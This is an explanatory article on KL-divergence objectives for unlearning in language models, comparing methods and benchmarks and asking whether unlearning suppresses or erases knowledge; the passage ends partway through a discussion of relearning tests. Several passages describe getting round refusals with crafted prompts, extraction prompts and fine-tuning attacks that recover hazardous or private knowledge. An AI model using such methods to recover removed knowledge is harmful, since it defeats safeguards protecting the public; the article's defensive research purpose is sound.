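# KL divergence minimisation as an unlearning objective for language models: suppression or erasure

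## What are unlearning, a reference model and KL divergence?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something specific from a machine-learning model after training, such as one person's data, a novel, or knowledge of how to make a pathogen. The obvious method is to train a new model on data that excludes the unwanted material. Repeating the whole training run is expensive for a large language model, so most methods alter the finished model instead. One way to do this is to change the model's output probabilities until they match those of a second model, called the reference model. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ.

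A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs each token's probability of coming next, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). These probabilities add up to one. Software picks a token according to them, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. At each training step, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training on a finished model, with text chosen for some purpose.

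Training does not assign each fact a specific location in a model's weights. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that an administrator can delete a row from a database table, but nobody can find one training example in a model's weights and remove it. The weights hold statistical relationships instead. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that, for some books, those relationships are strong enough that the model can produce the text word for word, or nearly so.

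### Reasons to unlearn

Privacy was the first motivation for unlearning. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, according to Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, and most of the early work responded to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people require companies to erase their personal data. If a company has already trained a model on the data, deleting the data does not change the model. Researchers commonly read the regulation as covering the model too, though Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still very much open to debate.

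Copyright concerns followed, and Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. One court has already ruled on memorisation in a case about music. According to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*, judges in Munich found that two versions of Suno's model reproducibly contained six well-known songs. In the United States, Lemley and Cooper expect courts to ask whether extracting a particular work from the model is straightforward, and to find a copy only if it is. (Lemley has represented defendants in some of these cases.) Under a rule like that, a developer who made the text hard to extract might satisfy a court even if traces of it stayed in the weights.

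The third motive is hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worry about models that help someone to build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can get round refusals with carefully built prompts. A model that lacks the knowledge could not reveal it even then. An alternative is to filter the material out of the training data, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, consider precise filtering impractical at the scale of modern training sets. *ConceptGuard* (2026) adds that filtering out a concept with both good and bad uses would remove the good uses too. Crude unlearning carries the same risk. Li and colleagues concede that removing knowledge of cybersecurity may harm defenders as much as attackers, and suggest keeping an unrestricted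 version of the model for approved users.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, regard privacy as the most workable of these uses, because it involves removing a set of identifiable data points. They consider controlling what a model can do harder, since a model may rebuild a lost capability by combining harmless knowledge it kept.

### Removing data or removing a concept

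Deleting data and removing a concept are different goals, and a method can achieve one without the other. Data deletion aims for the model that the developer would have obtained by training on everything except the deleted examples. Training involves random choices, so retraining can produce many different models. The formal definition therefore compares probability distributions over models, and counts unlearning as successful if the models it produces are statistically hard to tell apart from retrained ones. This definition doesn't require the model to fail on the deleted examples. If a model can learn the same thing from the remaining data, the retrained model gets those examples right, and so should the unlearned one.

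Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a toy training set of shapes that contains many circles and few stars. The developer deletes two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still classifies the two circles correctly, because it has seen many others, but it now gets the star wrong. Removing the concept "circle or star" requires removing much more, because the target is then a model trained without any circles or stars. The three deleted shapes are only samples of what has to be removed. In practice nobody can list every passage in a web-sized training set that bears on virology, for example, so a method for removing concepts has to generalise from samples, as learning does.

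Researchers have not agreed on names for the two targets. Triantafillou and colleagues call data deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for concepts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, instead want to keep "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified dataset and use words such as "suppression" or "editing" for most of the rest. They have a point that requests to remove knowledge can be vague. For example, a request to remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France leaves open whether the model should also stop completing sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Requests also vary in breadth, and *From Domains to Instances* (2026) contrasts forgetting the whole domain "Harry Potter" with forgetting the single statement that Ron is 16 years old. Work on hazardous knowledge, including that of Lee and colleagues, nevertheless uses "unlearning"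 for concepts and capabilities, and the dispute about suppression and erasure is mostly about those.

Developers give an unlearning method two collections of text. The forget set shows what the model should lose, and the retain set shows what it should keep. In data deletion, the two sets together make up the training data. In concept removal, they are samples that someone has compiled, and the forget set may include text the model never trained on.

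The original model is the model before unlearning, with the concept still in it. An oracle model is trained from scratch on the same data with the concept filtered out. It represents the ideal result because it never learned the concept. However, Bogen and colleagues point out that an image model could still produce something that looks like Spiderman even if every copyrighted image of him were removed from its training data, because such models generalise. Building an oracle also requires a full training run, which unlearning is meant to avoid, so oracles are mainly used in small experiments.

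A reference model is the model whose output probabilities the trained model has to match. On the forget set, it might be an oracle or a substitute that lacks the concept and is easier to obtain. On the retain set, it is usually the original model, because the aim there is to change nothing. The term can be confusing because papers use it differently. Lee and colleagues use it for the original model, while the TOFU benchmark uses it for a model that never saw the forget set.

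Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, come up repeatedly. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues invented 200 authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each and fine-tuned models on all of them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, and the result is compared with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy that Li and colleagues built, consists of four-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An unlearning method does well if accuracy on these questions falls while accuracy on general tests holds up. The 2024 WMDP paper reports 4,157 questions; the set in current use has about 3,670, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks down as roughly 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

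### KL divergence in both directions

Let p be the reference model's probabilities for the next token and q those of the model in training, with pᵢ and qᵢ for the probabilities of token i. KL divergence comes in two versions, depending on which distribution stands first:

Forward KL: KL(reference || model) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Reverse KL: KL(model || reference) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the result is in units called nats. Both versions are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. They generally give different values, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

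Suppose the prompt is "The young wizard packed his trunk for his first year at" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The original model, which was trained on Harry Potter, assigns a probability of 0.90 to "Hogwarts". The reference model here lacks the concept and spreads its probability over ordinary continuations.

| Next token | Original model | Reference model | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
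|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 3.43 |
| school | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1.38 | −0.14 |
| college | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.86 | −0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.16 | 3.20 |

The forward KL is 2.16 nats and the reverse KL is 3.20, and different rows contribute most to each. Forward KL weights each token by the reference's probability. "Hogwarts" contributes little because the reference gives it only 0.02, and most of the divergence comes from "school" and "college", to which the original model gives much less probability than the reference does. Reverse KL weights each token by the model's own probability, so it is large almost entirely because the original model gives "Hogwarts" 0.90.

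Forward KL, in short, punishes a model for giving too little probability to tokens that the reference considers likely. Reverse KL punishes it for giving probability to tokens that the reference considers unlikely. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) uses the customary names for the resulting habits, "mode-covering" for forward and "mode-seeking" for reverse. (A mode is a peak in the distribution.)

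The difference between forward and reverse KL shows when training stops short of a perfect match. Imagine that one fine-tuned model ends at 0.30, 0.43 and 0.27 for the three tokens, and another at 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01. The first still produces "Hogwarts" nearly a third of the time, but the ratio between the other two words is roughly the same as in the reference. Its forward KL is 0.28 and its reverse KL is 0.58. The second matches the reference on "Hogwarts" but almost never produces "college". Its forward KL is 1.09 and its reverse KL is 0.43. The first model is therefore closer to the reference by forward KL, and the second is closer by reverse KL. Someone who mainly wants the unwanted word gone may prefer the second model, while someone who wants the outputs to look like those of a model that never read the books may prefer the first.

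The choice of direction does not matter if the model matches the reference perfectly, because both versions are then zero. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, add that the model in training must be able to represent the reference's distribution and that the optimisation must run to completion. They study distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities, and a small student often cannot match a large teacher. Their students trained with reverse KL were more confident in their predictions than those trained with forward KL (0.91 on average, against 0.75), and more confident than the teacher. Their outputs were also less varied, and they were closer to the teacher on a measure of text overlap. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends forward KL, which gave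 a lower prediction error on text in its comparison (2.42 nats, against 2.70). These results do not show which direction is better for distillation in general, and neither comparison involved unlearning.

### From a divergence to a training signal

Papers on unlearning sometimes write their objective as a KL divergence and sometimes as a cross-entropy. For forward KL with a fixed reference this makes no difference to training. The cross-entropy between reference and model is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, and it splits into two parts:

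cross-entropy = entropy of the reference + forward KL

The entropy of the reference, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how spread out the reference's probabilities are. In the example, the sum is 2.91 = 0.75 + 2.16, where 0.75 is the entropy. Fine-tuning changes the model but not the reference, so the entropy stays constant. Because a constant has zero slope, both objectives have the same gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that training makes.

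A language model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient of forward KL with respect to the logit of token i is qᵢ − pᵢ. For the original model in the example, this gives 0.88 for "Hogwarts", −0.54 for "school" and −0.34 for "college". Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the logit of "Hogwarts" and raises the other two, with smaller changes as the probabilities come to agree. Ordinary training on text follows the same rule, but its target gives probability 1 to the token that actually came next and 0 to every other token. With a reference model, the target is that model's full set of probabilities.

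Reverse KL has no such shortcut, because the entropy in its formula is that of the model being trained and changes at every step. Its gradient for token i is qᵢ × (ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) − reverse KL), which gives 0.55, −0.33 and −0.22 in the example. Because of the factor qᵢ, a token that the model already gives almost no probability receives almost no correction, even if the reference model gives it a high probability.

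The divergence above is measured at a single position in a single text. A training objective sums it over the positions in each text and averages the sums over a collection of texts. The average covers only those texts, so a low value on the forget set does not guarantee a low value on prompts of a different kind.

Two models with quite different weights can output the same probabilities. When fine-tuning has brought a model's outputs close to zero KL divergence from those of a reference model without the concept, the concept may therefore be either suppressed or erased. If it is suppressed, the weights still hold it in a form that is easy to recover. If it is erased, it is no easier to recover than from a model that never learned it. One way to tell which has happened is a relearning test, which fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how fast the concept returns.

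How much the difference between suppression and erasure matters depends on why someone wants the concept removed. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, suggest that data-protection law may demand real removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression of outputs. The claim about harmful knowledge may hold for a model that stays on its developer's servers and that customers cannot fine-tune. It is much harder to accept for a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can fine-tune it.

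## How is KL divergence used to make a model forget?

Papers on unlearning use "KL minimisation" for two different procedures. The first minimises divergence from the original model on the retain set and relies on another part of the loss to cause forgetting. The second minimises divergence from a reference model on the forget set, which removes the concept only if the reference model lacks it. If the reference were the original model, the divergence would be zero before training began, and nothing would change.

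### KL on the retain set

The baseline that Maini and colleagues call "KL Minimization" in TOFU is a retain-set method. Its loss has two terms:

loss = −(prediction loss on the forget set) + (average KL(original || model) on the retain set)

Ordinary training reduces the prediction loss, which is −ln q for each token that came next, where q is the probability the model gave it. The minus sign in front of the loss reverses this, so each step makes the forget-set answers less likely. This is gradient ascent, and it causes all the forgetting. The KL term is computed only on retain-set text. It is zero at the first step, when the model and the original are identical, and it counteracts the ascent only after the ascent has begun to damage the model's predictions on that text.

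Gradient ascent has no target, so it has no natural stopping point. In the wizard example, it pushes down the logit of "Hogwarts" with a strength of 1 − q. This strength rises from 0.10 at the start, when q is 0.90, to 0.98 when q has fallen to 0.02, so the push is stronger after the model has largely stopped producing the word. The loss can keep falling indefinitely because ln q has no lower limit. The forget term also does not determine which words should replace "Hogwarts".

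The TOFU results are consistent with this. Maini and colleagues score forgetting with a statistical test. A p-value above 0.05 would mean that the unlearned model's answers look no different from those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors. With two authors to forget, none of their four baselines reached that level, even after ten epochs (passes through the forget set). With larger forget sets, some runs scored well on forgetting, but by then the models were unusable. After two epochs of KL Minimization, Llama-2-7B answered a question about an author's career plans with half a sentence that ended in "running running running".

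The KL term can also prevent most of the forgetting along with the damage to other knowledge. *Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) reports runs of negative preference optimisation (NPO) with and without the term on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC News articles. NPO lowers the probability of forget-set text, as gradient ascent does, but pushes less hard as that probability falls. The score is the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. The original model scored 63 on questions about the articles to be forgotten and 55 on questions about the others. NPO alone reduced both scores to about 7 or 8. With the KL term added at the same learning rate, they were 59 and 51.

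### KL as a push away from the unwanted model

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) also use a baseline called "KL" in *RESTOR*, but its loss differs from TOFU's. They trained Llama-3 8B on passages containing false facts about 50 famous people, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela, and then applied unlearning methods to undo the harm. Their KL method *maximises* KL(model || corrupted model) on those passages, where the corrupted model is the one that has learned the falsehoods. The method also includes ordinary training on web text to protect the model's other knowledge.

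Here, training increases the KL divergence from the reference model, but doesn't specify what the model should output instead. The divergence is largest when the model puts all its probability on the token to which the reference assigns the lowest probability. If the original model in the wizard example were the reference, the model that maximises the divergence would always continue with "college". With a full vocabulary, it would always produce some absurd token.

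Before the corruption, the model answered about 66% of questions about these people correctly. The harm depended on how many true but unrelated facts surrounded the false ones. With 20 true facts for every five false ones, accuracy fell to 45.7%, and the KL method lowered it further, to 42.0%. Gradient ascent lowered it to 35.3%, while NPO raised it to 63.4%. *RESTOR* reports that, of the answers the corruption had spoiled, the KL method restored 39% and changed 50% to a different wrong answer. It also lost 26% of the answers the corruption had left intact. The KL method would still have scored well on a test that checked only whether the false answers were gone.

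The KL method did much better when the forget set contained only the false facts. Accuracy rose to 57.7% in the same setting and to between 58.7% and 61.5% in the others. This is plausibly because training a model to differ from the corrupted model on every token also moves it away from everything the corrupted model gets right, and a cleaner forget set contains less correct material. These results are weak evidence about methods that minimise a divergence, because those methods move the model towards a target, and their results depend on which target is chosen.

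### An oracle as the reference

The obvious choice of target is an oracle's output. The loss is KL(oracle || model) on the forget set, or the reverse, and the target probabilities for the wizard prompt are 0.02 for "Hogwarts", 0.60 for "school" and 0.38 for "college". Vasilev and colleagues call the outputs of a retrained model the gold standard for this purpose. Outside small experiments, training an oracle takes too much compute, so a practical method has to estimate its probabilities with less.

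### The uniform distribution

The cheapest estimate is to give every token the same probability. Vasilev and colleagues include a method of this kind among their baselines, here called MaxEnt for "maximum entropy". It uses reverse KL, which takes a simple form with a uniform reference. If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary,

KL(model || uniform) = ln V − entropy of the model

so minimising the divergence means making the model's predictions as spread out as possible. MaxEnt needs no second model, and a normal prediction loss on the retain set protects other knowledge.

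A uniform output is a poor imitation of ignorance, though. Someone who has never heard of Hogwarts still knows English, and knows that a first year is usually at a school or college. The oracle's probabilities in the example have an entropy of 0.75 nats, against 1.10 for a uniform distribution over three tokens. The gap is much larger with a real vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a uniform model would give "school" and a semicolon the same probability of 0.00002.

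Unlearning aims to produce a model that has learned everything except one concept. Vasilev and colleagues defend uniform probabilities by noting that untrained networks produce nearly uniform outputs, but an untrained network has learned nothing. By their own figures, the MUSE-News model retrained without the forgotten articles still scores 34 on questions about them and 20 when continuing their text, because it can draw on general knowledge, other news in its training data and the patterns of English prose. A model with uniform outputs would score close to zero.

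MaxEnt made the model forget almost nothing in these experiments. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, the score on facts to be forgotten went from 68.4 to 68.1. In another test, the model had to complete product descriptions from an online marketplace seller it was supposed to forget, and the word overlap was 89.3 before unlearning and 89.4 after. These were baseline runs in a paper that promotes a rival method, and a higher learning rate might have made the model forget more.

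### Lowering the token that appears in the text

The original model already knows English, so its own probabilities are a better starting point than uniform ones. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, take a forget-set text and, at each position, subtract a constant γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next:

target logit = original logit − γ, for the token in the text
target logit = original logit, for every other token

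The freed probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to what they had before. For the wizard prompt, γ = 3 gives a target of 0.31 for "Hogwarts", 0.41 for "school" and 0.28 for "college". With γ = 10, "Hogwarts" drops to 0.0004 and the other two rise to 0.60 and 0.40. The model then learns these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimising forward KL because the targets are fixed. UNDIAL needs one extra pass of the original model over the forget set, and it can work without a retain set.

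Unlike gradient ascent, this training has an end point, and the difference shows in how well the model writes afterwards. Dong and colleagues took passages that the small model GPT-Neo 125M had memorised and measured how much of them it still reproduced, using overlapping runs of three tokens. The overlap fell from 0.202 to 0.111 with γ = 3, and to 0.019 with γ = 10. Average accuracy on six language-understanding tests hardly changed (0.503 before, 0.499 with γ = 10). MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human text, fell further, from 0.72 to 0.67 with γ = 3 and 0.45 with γ = 10. Gradient ascent scored only 0.12 on MAUVE at an overlap of 0.092, a level of forgetting comparable to the γ = 3 run.

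UNDIAL probably reduces fluency because its target lowers the logit of whatever token comes next, even when that token is unrelated to the concept. Suppose the forget set contains the wizard sentence and the model has reached "for his first year". An oracle without knowledge of the concept would give "at" a high probability, and so would the original model, say 0.80. Subtracting 10 from the logit gives "at" a target probability of about 0.0002, which is further from the oracle's than the original model's was. Dong and colleagues found a better trade-off between forgetting and fluency with a variant that trains only on nouns or named entities.

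Vasilev and colleagues found the same problem another way, by measuring the KL divergence between UNDIAL's targets and the outputs of the retrained MUSE-News model, averaged over 100 forget-set samples. At every γ they tried, the targets were no closer to the retrained model's outputs than the original model's outputs were. Reducing γ only brought the distance back to that of the original model.

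Their alternative, Unilogit, makes two changes. It removes γ by setting the text token's probability to exactly 1/V, the uniform value, and sharing the rest among the other tokens in their existing proportions. The logit that achieves this, for token k, is

target logit = ln( Σ exp(logit of token i) / (V − 1) ), summed over all tokens except k

It also computes the target from the model's current state instead of from the original model, on the assumption that successful unlearning brings the model closer to the oracle at each step and so provides a better starting point. The loss combines reverse KL to this target, for forgetting, with forward KL to the original model, to protect the retain set. For the wizard prompt, the first target is 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. "Hogwarts" still gets 0.33 only because the toy vocabulary has three tokens. With 50,000 tokens, the three probabilities would be 0.00002,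 0.60 and 0.40.

Unilogit's targets moved closer to the retrained model as training went on. With retain scores held equal, reverse KL forgot more than forward KL, and the current model was a better starting point than the original. The MUSE-News scores are still disappointing. All the unlearning runs below include a loss on the retain set.

| Model | Score on forgotten articles | Score on retained articles |
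|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3 | 55.0 |
| Retrained without the forgotten articles | 33.9 | 52.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL on the retain set | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| MaxEnt | 54.4 | 50.0 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 4, low learning rate | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 4, high learning rate | 18.7 | 26.5 |
| Unilogit | 52.4 | 50.9 |

Unilogit has the best trade-off of these, but it covers only about a third of the distance from the original to the retrained model. UNDIAL either forgets very little or overshoots and halves the retain score, though Dong and colleagues, who used a different training set-up on the same benchmark, found that it beat gradient ascent and NPO. A separate test for whether a model has trained on a given text gave −99.8 for the original model and 0 for the retrained one. Every Unilogit and MaxEnt run stayed at −99.7 or lower, so by this test the models appeared not to have unlearned anything.

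Unilogit did much better elsewhere. On RWKU it cut the score on forgotten facts from 68.4 to 20.4, while the score on related facts fell from 77.5 to 65.7. Even at its strongest, UNDIAL only cut the score on forgotten facts to 56.9. On the marketplace listings of a medium-sized seller, Unilogit reduced the word overlap from 89.3 to 0.2, with hardly any loss on similar listings (80.8 to 78.2). An overlap of 0.2 may be too low, because product descriptions share a lot of vocabulary and a model that had never seen these listings would presumably guess some of the words.

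### Reweighting the original model

Removing one token at a time leaves a gap when other tokens carry the same concept. If the original model's second choice after "Hogwarts" is another school from the books, UNDIAL and Unilogit both promote it. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, avoid this by having the original model judge which tokens show knowledge of the concept. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory or ELM, runs each forget-set text through the original model three times: once as it stands, once after a prompt that presents the writer as an expert in the subject, and once after a prompt that presents the writer as a novice. The target for each token is

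target ∝ original × (original with novice prompt / original with expert prompt)^η

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. By Bayes' rule, the ratio measures how strongly a token suggests that a novice wrote the text. Tokens typical of an expert lose probability, including those that don't appear in the text, and η sets how much. The loss is a cross-entropy to this fixed target, and so forward KL in effect.

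For the wizard prompt, suppose the expert prompt gives "Hogwarts", "school" and "college" probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the novice prompt gives them 0.70, 0.16 and 0.14. With η = 3, the target probabilities are 0.02, 0.39 and 0.59. "Hogwarts" is as unlikely as under the oracle, but "college" has overtaken "school" because the novice prompt raised its probability by a larger factor.

However, Gandikota and colleagues use η = 500. Taken literally, the formula then puts practically all the probability on the single token with the highest ratio, here "college", whereas an ignorant model would spread its guesses. This may help explain why the smaller models needed a further loss term to keep their writing fluent. That term trains the model on text generated from the same target after a remark that the subject is harmful and a change of topic would be welcome. In sample outputs, the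 unlearned model likewise responds to a question about engineering influenza by requesting "a different topic instead", which a model that had merely never studied virology would have no reason to do.

ELM greatly reduces accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, with little loss of general knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr fell from 64.4% to 29.7% in biology and from 44.3% to 27.2% in cybersecurity, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 56.6%. Llama-3 70B fell from 82.4% to 33.7% in biology and lost 2.5 points on MMLU. An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a method at a time, suggests that the target matters. With random targets in place of the reweighted ones, Zephyr still scored 57.9% in biology. Without the retain term, its MMLU accuracy fell to 23.6%. ELM also helps preserve general knowledge by changing only small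 add-on matrices in a few early layers. Training those layers without this restriction, using the same loss, lowered MMLU accuracy to 45.2%.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, arrive at nearly the same formula by a different route. Instead of prompting one model twice, they train two small auxiliary models, one that has the unwanted knowledge and one that does not:

target ∝ original × (small model without the concept / small model with it)^α

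Training the small models takes much less compute than training an oracle, but the method assumes that they differ from each other in much the same way as the original model differs from its oracle. For TOFU, each has one billion parameters, and the one without the concept has trained only on the retain set, so it is in effect a small oracle. If the model without the concept gave probabilities of 0.04, 0.56 and 0.40 for the wizard prompt, and the model with it gave 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12, then α = 1.5 would produce a target of 0.02, 0.56 and 0.42.

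A developer can generate text directly from this combination by running all three models side by side. Two 1-billion-parameter models add about 25% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter one. Alternatively, the developer can distil the combination into the original model, using a KL loss on the forget set alone. Merchant and Levy make the model being trained the first argument of the divergence, which makes the loss reverse KL. The small model with the concept holds exactly the data that the developer wants to get rid of, and somebody could leak it. Dong and colleagues raise this drawback about auxiliary models in general.

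Merchant and Levy report that the distilled model beat all earlier unlearning methods, by a large margin on TOFU for most of the training settings they tried, and by a small margin on the MUSE-News questions. When they sampled many answers to the same question to check whether forgotten facts would eventually appear, the distilled model leaked no more than a retrained one. They also warn against forgetting too much. To test how a trading strategy would have performed in 2007, an analyst needs a model that gives a recession the probability people gave it at the time, say 20%. A model that assigns recessions almost no probability would be as misleading as one that retains knowledge of the crash.

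The table below lists the targets for the wizard prompt. The figures for ELM and Divergence Decoding depend on the invented inputs above, so the table illustrates how the methods work and does not rank them.

| Reference | Hogwarts | school | college | KL on the forget set | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | none | – |
| Oracle | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.38 | either direction | a full training run |
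| Uniform (MaxEnt) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | reverse | nothing extra |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 | forward | one pass of the original model |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | forward | one pass of the original model |
| Unilogit | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | reverse | the current model's own outputs |
| ELM, η = 3 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.59 | forward | three passes of the original model |
| ELM, η = 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | forward | three passes of the original model |
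| Divergence Decoding, α = 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.42 | reverse | two small auxiliary models |

### Does the target itself contain the concept?

A reference built from the original model may still contain some of the information the model is meant to forget. Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multi-Modal LLM Unlearning*, using models that accept images as well as text. They took a model that had never seen the private facts, trained it on the unlearning targets, and then tested it on those facts. It learned a substantial amount from UNDIAL's targets, when it would have learned nothing from targets free of the private information. The toy figures suggest how this happens, since a target of 0.31 for "Hogwarts" lowers the word's probability in the original model but raises it in a model that starts at 0.02.

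Gu and colleagues also measured how far each target lies from the original model's output, as KL(target || original). UNDIAL's targets were fairly close. Refusals such as "I don't know" contained almost no private information but were very far away, because the original model would almost never have given that answer. When they varied the strength of UNDIAL and one similar method, forgetting tended to be better when the targets contained less private information, and the model's other abilities tended to suffer more damage when the targets were farther from the original output.

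The advice to remove the private information while staying close to the original is sensible only up to a point, because an oracle is not always close to the original either. For the wizard prompt, the oracle's distance from the original is 2.16 nats, more than double that of UNDIAL with γ = 3, because a model that lacked the relevant knowledge would answer that prompt very differently. A good target should stay close to the original wherever an oracle would, such as on the word "at" in the earlier example.

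Gu and colleagues' own method builds the teacher by changing the original model's activations, the thousands of intermediate values each layer computes as it processes a token. They set the largest activations to zero in the layers' feed-forward blocks, where earlier research locates much of a model's factual knowledge, but only at tokens that name the relevant people or things or that represent the image. For text, they then restore the teacher's original logits at the names in the answer to keep the target from drifting too far. The student learns from the result by forward KL, with a normal prediction loss on the retain set. The method requires an additional pass through the altered teacher. On a benchmark of invented private facts, it had the best balance between forgetting and remembering for Qwen3.5-9B, however much the model had to forget, and was competitive for Gemma4-E4B. The method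 relies on the assumption that large activations hold the private facts, which the good scores support only indirectly.

### Replacing KL with a bounded divergence

Refusals are attractive targets, despite their distance from the model's usual outputs, because they need no second model and contain none of the unwanted facts. However, they can make the KL loss very large. Suppose the target is the answer "No idea", so the first token should be "No" with probability 1. Forward KL is then −ln q, where q is the model's probability for "No". If q is one in a million, the loss is 13.8 nats, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. Training therefore begins with a large correction, while the model is still intact.

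Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, replace KL with the Jensen-Shannon divergence in a method they call JensUn. For two distributions P and Q, it compares each with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P || M) + ½ KL(Q || M)

M is always at least half of P and at least half of Q, so the ratios P/M and Q/M can't exceed 2. Each KL term is therefore at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and so is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is their average. Swapping P and Q doesn't change it. JensUn uses this divergence twice, to pull the model towards "No idea" on the forget set and towards the original model on the retain set.

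The bound makes training gentler. If q is 0.01, forward KL pushes up the logit of "No" with a strength of 0.99, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence pushes it up with a strength of ½ q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q), or about 0.02. Singh and colleagues say this let them train for much longer without ruining the model, and that their own trials with KL confirm it. But the formula also implies that the push almost vanishes when the target is extremely unlikely, so learning could be slow to start.

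One test of JensUn used 100 questions about little-known historical facts. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 rephrasings of the question, with and without other questions in front. By this standard, the share of facts Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could recall fell from 76% to zero. Its MMLU score and its accuracy on related questions (52.6% before, 52.3% after) were almost unchanged. In head-to-head comparisons of general answers, the unlearned model won 47% of the time against the original, where 50% would mean equal quality. Gradient ascent also reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts to zero, but it did the same to accuracy on the related questions.

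Forgetting was less selective on RWKU. Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on the facts it was meant to forget fell from 78.6% to 6.1%, but its accuracy on related questions also fell, from 60.8% to 42.4%. A model trained to say "No idea" has learned to give a particular answer and may not have lost the fact. It doesn't respond like someone who had never heard of Hogwarts, who would usually guess.

When Singh and colleagues scored unlearned models on the worst-case result across many phrasings of each question, instead of on a single phrasing, the models' measured knowledge rose by as much as 29 percentage points. Many of the scores for UNDIAL, Unilogit and ELM come from tests that use only one phrasing per question, so they may overstate how much those models have forgotten, even before anyone fine-tunes them.

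## How can suppression be told apart from erasure?

Suppose an unlearned model scores 26% on four-choice questions about a concept, where guessing gives 25%. The model may have lost the concept, it may still have the concept but no longer use it to answer, or the unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it fails at everything. Forget-set accuracy can't distinguish these cases. A low KL divergence from an oracle is evidence against the third, because a broken model would not match the oracle's fluent predictions, but a suppressed concept could still reappear on other prompts or after further training.

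*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested models that had unlearned TOFU's fictional authors. Several fine-tuning methods scored above 0.91 on the benchmark's statistical test of forgetting, where any score above 0.05 is a pass. Other prompts, designed to extract the information, still succeeded 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 88% on a model without unlearning.

Failed prompts can't prove that a concept is gone, since the next prompt may show that it is still there. Fine-tuning is a more powerful probe because it acts on the weights directly, so most attempts to tell suppression from erasure use a relearning test.

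### Running a relearning test

The tester first chooses the training data. Lee and colleagues fine-tune on forget-set text, which gives the model the most help. Singh and colleagues assume that an attacker would not have that text, so they mainly use the retain set and unrelated real-world facts.

The choice of training data can decide the result. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors by representation misdirection (RMU). This method, which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction. The test measured extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model can complete an answer word for word from a smaller part of it. The unlearned model started at 0.035. One epoch on the retain set raised the score to 0.039 and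 one epoch on the forget set to 0.038, but one epoch on both together raised it to 0.461. Training length may explain part of the difference, because an epoch on the forget set alone is only about 50 steps.

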